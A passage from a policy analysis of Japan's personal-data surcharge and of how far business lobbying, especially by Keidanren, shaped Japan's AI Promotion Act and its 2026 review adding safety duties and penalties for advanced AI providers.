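The surcharge can apply when a company obtains data dishonestly, gives it to others without the necessary consent, passes it to people likely to use it illegally, or abuses the new exception. It applies only if the company failed to take due care, the case involves more than 1,000 people, and the harm to their rights is not minor. The company pays roughly what it earned from the conduct. Repeat offenders pay more, and companies that report themselves pay less.

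If a data broker sells 5,000 people's details for 10 million yen without their consent, it could owe a surcharge of about 10 million yen. A retailer that loses five million customers' records because of poor security would owe no surcharge. The government had considered a wider surcharge, but the final version excludes security failures. Europe's data protection law, by contrast, allows fines for poor security, which can be based on a company's worldwide turnover.

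The amendment also leaves out a plan to let approved consumer organizations sue to stop violations and recover money for victims. Critics in the Diet said these omissions weakened deterrence and redress. The government called its approach a "small start" and promised to review the surcharge's conditions.

Takagi has pointed out that the personal information law is about more than leaks, which is an argument for concentrating on misuse. But people whose data leaks because a company neglected security are also harmed, and a surcharge limited to what the company earned gives it little reason to spend more on protecting them.

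Businesses failed to keep surcharges out of the law, but the surcharge that was adopted is narrow. A company that can document its checks on partners and its internal controls has a good chance of avoiding it, but one that relies only on a partner's promise to use data just for statistics may still have to pay, according to the government's answers in the Diet. The amendment also doubles the maximum prison term and fine for some kinds of data theft and bars contractors from using clients' data for their own purposes, such as training AI models.

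The surcharge and the exception are not yet in force but are due to start by 16 July 2028. The commission still has to write the rules that will determine which AI development qualifies. Keidanren asked in 2025 for close dialogue with the commission on these rules.

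## How much Keidanren changed the outcome

In February 2024 a small group working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) drafted a law with binding duties for developers of advanced AI. The government's bill, submitted a year later, only required companies to cooperate. If business lobbying weakened Japan's AI rules, the effect should be easiest to find in the months between the draft and the bill.

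### The draft the government left behind

Five volunteers in a working group of the LDP's AI project team wrote the draft, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). All were outside experts: four lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. They compared new rules in the European Union, the United States and China, and asked whether Japan should regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models, by law.

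BSA (2024), a US-based software association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, described the draft's terms in its reply of 11 April. The draft covered designated developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. These developers would have had to set up systems for carrying out seven duties, including testing safety in-house and through outsiders, having third parties look for vulnerabilities, and publishing what a model can and cannot do. They would also have had to report regularly to the government or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute.

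The retreat from this plan was gradual. On the same day as BSA's reply, the LDP team published *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), which proposed relying mainly on voluntary action, with as little hard law as necessary. In May the government's AI Strategy Team still planned to examine whether a law was needed for developers of high-risk, high-impact AI, according to *「AI制度に関する考え方」について（概要）* (2024). In August Prime Minister Kishida told the AI Institutional Study Group to use guidelines as the base.

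Jiji Press reported on 26 December that the AI Strategy Council had adopted the draft interim report that day, with its preference for voluntary action. The bill followed on 28 February 2025.

The LDP was therefore already moving toward lighter rules in April, before the Study Group, which included Keidanren, was set up. But the April and May papers left room for a law on advanced developers, and Kishida's principles did not rule one out. The option seems to have disappeared between August and December, in closed meetings that Keidanren's representative, Miho Naganuma, could attend.

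Tonomura and Ikegai were also members of the Study Group, and Okada sat on its parent council, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the first joint meeting (*AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024). Three of the five people who wrote the draft therefore took part in the process that dropped the duties they had proposed, so the panel had members who knew how to write a stricter law. The three may have changed their minds, lost the argument or accepted the government's instructions.

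### Keidanren and the other lobbies

The case for Keidanren's influence rests on its seat and on the similarity between its views and the result. Keidanren had argued since 2020 that AI's risk depends on how people use it. The interim report also rejected rules aimed only at large foundation models and favored judging actual risks, according to Hiroki Habuka's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the American think tank CSIS.

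But BSA had asked for the same thing in direct response to the February draft. It warned against defining frontier models and attaching new duties to them, and wanted the rules to target high-risk uses such as decisions on jobs, credit or medical treatment. No Keidanren opinion on the draft has been found. The written evidence that BSA argued against this plan is therefore stronger than the evidence that Keidanren did.

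BSA supported the aims of the LDP's draft law and accepted risk assessments and internal testing for high-risk systems. It mainly asked the LDP to drop compulsory outside testing and audits, which it thought premature until standards had matured, and to let developers withhold trade secrets. The Act has no testing duties, so it is less strict than what BSA requested.

The Japan Association of New Economy, led by Hiroshi Mikitani of the online retailer Rakuten, took the position closest to the final result. In its *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書*, submitted in January 2025 but misdated 2024, it objected to penalties and preferred to make the system effective through "certain duties". It also accepted that the government needed powers to investigate bad actors, and worried that foreign competitors would ignore rules that Japanese companies obeyed.

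This closely matches the Act, but the association wrote its opinion in January, in response to a December draft that already took this approach, and it marked the passage on penalties "agree". The opinion may have helped to keep penalties out of the final text, but it came too late to have influenced their absence from the draft.

JEITA also commented on the interim report. Its most detailed opinion from early 2024, *AIと著作権に関する考え方について（素案）に対する意見* (2024), concerns copyright. JEITA wanted the culture agency to make clear that developers would rarely infringe copyright by training a model, and it objected to having to retrain models whenever a rights holder reported pirated material. These are demands for lighter obligations, but they are weak evidence of why the Act has no penalties.

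Both JEITA and the Japan Association of New Economy have complained that the government gives industry too little time to respond. JEITA had about three weeks to comment on the copyright guidance. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy objected in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the consultation on the national AI plan had lasted less than a week, which was too short to gather industry's views. Business groups evidently do not think they control public consultations, though they may still get a better hearing in private.

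### The government's own motives

The Cabinet Office justifies the Act partly by citing Japan's slow development and use of AI. Officials who fear that Japan is falling behind have a reason to avoid burdening companies, whether or not anyone lobbies them. The LDP's white paper was subtitled "toward the world's most AI-friendly country", and others in Japan besides Keidanren's members wanted more investment.

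But concern about investment was also compatible with a stricter law. The LDP team argued in its white paper that making AI safe would encourage people to develop and use it, and the AI Strategy Team wrote in May that innovation itself needed guardrails. Concern about investment explains why Japan wanted a law to promote AI, but not why the plan for duties on a few advanced developers disappeared.

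Habuka puts more weight on events abroad. When the LDP group wrote its draft, the United States and the EU seemed to be moving toward tougher rules. By the end of 2024, American voters had reelected Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Europeans were increasingly worried that their regulation had gone too far. Japan no longer risked being the only major democracy without a strict AI law.

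The dates support only part of this explanation. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, more than three weeks after the council adopted the draft interim report, and later revisions did not change the report's substance. The November election could have influenced the draft, but Kishida had set his principles in August. American politics probably helped rule out an option the government was already losing interest in.

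Habuka also argues that the LDP's loss of its majority in October 2024 made ambitious legislation harder to pass. This is less persuasive. Opposition members voted for the bill and Diet committees asked for effective measures, so a somewhat stricter bill might well have passed.

His account does not mention Keidanren. He criticizes how the Study Group worked rather than any of its members, saying its discussions were closed and non-transparent. He recommends an open process with people from many fields.

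### Keidanren's political weight

An older view in political science treats big business, the ministries and the LDP as an "iron triangle" that runs Japan. In the 1980s Michio Muramatsu and Ellis Krauss argued instead that Japan had a "patterned pluralism", in which many groups have influence but their ties to ministries and parties are fairly stable. On either view, Keidanren has better access to policymakers than a union of illustrators, but the two views differ on how often that access decides the outcome.

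Donations are part of this access. For decades, Keidanren coordinated companies' donations to political parties, which mainly benefited the LDP. It stopped in 1993, but since 2014 it has again urged its members to donate. It also grades parties' policies as a guide for members deciding whom to support.

This history makes it plausible that Keidanren influenced AI policy, but does not demonstrate it. The strict draft came from a group inside the LDP, the party with the most to lose from offending corporate donors. Donations might still have helped to get the draft shelved afterwards, but nobody appears to have produced evidence of this, and no study appears to have measured Keidanren's effect on AI policy.

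### The 2026 review as a test

In the autumn of 2026 the government reopened the question. Papers for the 22 October meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform cited AI-enabled cyberattacks and the possibility of AI systems rapidly improving themselves, as Akinai reported in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026). One of the council's experts, the University of Tokyo law professor George Shishido, proposed legally requiring AI developers to report to the government.

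Six days later Shishido chaired the first meeting of a Cabinet Office working group on revising the AI Promotion Act. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a report by the small online news outlet 日本時事新聞 based on the Cabinet Office's papers, lists seven members: Shishido, Ikegai, the computer scientist Naoaki Okazaki, the lawyers Tonomura and Jun Okada, Yosuke Okada of ABEJA, and Naganuma for Keidanren. The three members of the earlier panels who had helped write the 2024 draft were all back, but the consumer advisers' association had lost its seat.

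Keidanren's seat on a panel does not seem to have given it a veto. A veto should have been easier to use in a group half the size, yet on 11 November the secretariat proposed binding safety duties, compulsory reports to the government, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. A week later the working group received an outline of its conclusions.

### Whom the duties would cover

According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), the duties would apply to companies whose AI services could play a central part in serious harm. The outline covers cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. Other risks would stay under existing laws and guidelines.

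A service would also have to be used in Japan to a certain extent, and foreign providers would be covered on the same terms as Japanese ones. The group planned to consider exempting specialized systems that pose little risk by design, and it was wary of imposing the same duties on companies that only build another firm's model into their products.

The outline sets no numerical threshold. For comparison, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. One member of the working group doubted that computing power would remain a good measure and wanted tests of what a model can do.

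This approach departs from Keidanren's earlier advice to the EU, because the working group would select companies largely by the capability of their technology.

### Why penalties would come late

Under the outline, a company would face a penalty only for failing to report or defying the authorities, not for developing a dangerous model or neglecting safety. The working group reasoned that the government should continue to promote AI and that regulating development or use as such would be inappropriate. Officials most needed the ability to collect information quickly when serious harm had occurred or seemed likely.

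Suppose attackers use a company's model to shut down a hospital's network. The company would have to report the incident and answer the government's questions. If its answers showed that it had barely tested the model, officials could recommend better safeguards and then order them. If the company complied, it would face no penalty for the original lack of testing, even though patients had already been harmed. It could be punished for hiding the incident or ignoring the order.

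The outline is not entirely clear about whether companies can be penalized for not following recommendations. It lists breaches of reporting duties and orders as punishable, but also refers to penalties for ignoring recommendations. It gives no maximum penalty.

At the first meeting, a member raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the working group did not adopt direct penalties. Under its method, companies don't have to guess how much testing is enough to avoid punishment, but they can wait for an official request before taking safety seriously.

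By then, the government also had experience with the voluntary system. Some companies had not cooperated with its inquiries under Article 16. The outline does not name the companies or identify the inquiries.

Once companies refused to answer questions, officials could propose compulsory reporting and still follow the Study Group's principle of regulating only where voluntary effort falls short. The change in 2026 therefore does not necessarily mean that business lobbying failed.

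### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers of Sakana AI and OpenAI, and 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text of NTT's. The table compares the other three companies' requests with the outline.

| Company and request | Outline of 18 November |
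|---|---|
| Anthropic: clear rules and government oversight, limited to developers of the most advanced models | Binding duties for providers of high-capability AI |
| Anthropic: compulsory reports of serious incidents | Included |
| Anthropic: compulsory risk reports every six months | Reports after serious harm or at the government's request |
| Anthropic: one evaluation and one report that several countries accept | A general aim of consistency with foreign rules |
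| Google: no duties that companies must meet before releasing AI | Duty to take safety measures, with the timing apparently open |
| Google: incident reports limited to cases such as actual serious harm in Japan | Power to collect information even when serious harm is only feared |
| SB Intuitions: no more reporting than necessary, and care with trade secrets | Care with confidential information and no duplicate procedures |
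| SB Intuitions: rules that work equally on foreign providers | Foreign services covered if people in Japan use them enough |

The companies disagreed. Anthropic considered voluntary efforts insufficient, while Google warned against a rigid approach. The secretariat presented its proposal for duties and penalties at the same meeting, so the proposal cannot have come from the hearing. The companies may have had more influence on the promises about trade secrets and duplicate procedures, which appeared in the outline a week later, but BSA and others had been asking for similar protection since 2024.

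### Where Keidanren stood

No published Keidanren opinion on the 2026 review has been found, nor any published criticism of its seat on the working group. The minutes of the first meeting omit speakers' names, so they don't show whether Naganuma spoke for or against the new duties. Some members thought it might be time to require certain disclosures by law, while others feared that companies would become overcautious if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. Each view is consistent with something Keidanren has said before.

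The closest statement of Keidanren's position in 2026 concerns legal services. In January it told a government working group that regulation must not obstruct innovation (*生成AI等を用いたリーガルテックサービスの普及促進について*, 2026). It wanted officials to allow AI services that rewrite contracts based on the background to each deal, which may violate the ban on non-lawyers doing legal work for pay. It suggested conditions for allowing them, such as requiring companies to have people who can check the AI's output, or having lawyers supervise the service's development.

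The Justice Ministry published its view on AI legal services and the ban in August, and in October the government proposed using that view as a reference for other licensed professions. This sequence may reflect Keidanren's influence, although Akinai does not report why the ministry acted. It also suggests that Keidanren can accept duties when they come with permission to do something new.

The 2026 review is a limited test of Keidanren's power because the new duties would place little burden on most of its members. A manufacturer that builds a chatbot on an American model would probably escape the main obligations. Jiji Press thinks the government has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Keidanren might welcome a law that makes foreign suppliers pay to make their models safer. Japanese companies that develop their own powerful models would have more reason to object.

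The government presented an outline of the bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), carried by Tuoi Tre News. The bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and AI operators to report serious incidents, and it would let the government issue orders and punish companies that disobey them. The government intends to finalize the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. If Keidanren objects to the threshold or the penalties and the text then changes, that would be better evidence of its influence than anything from 2024.
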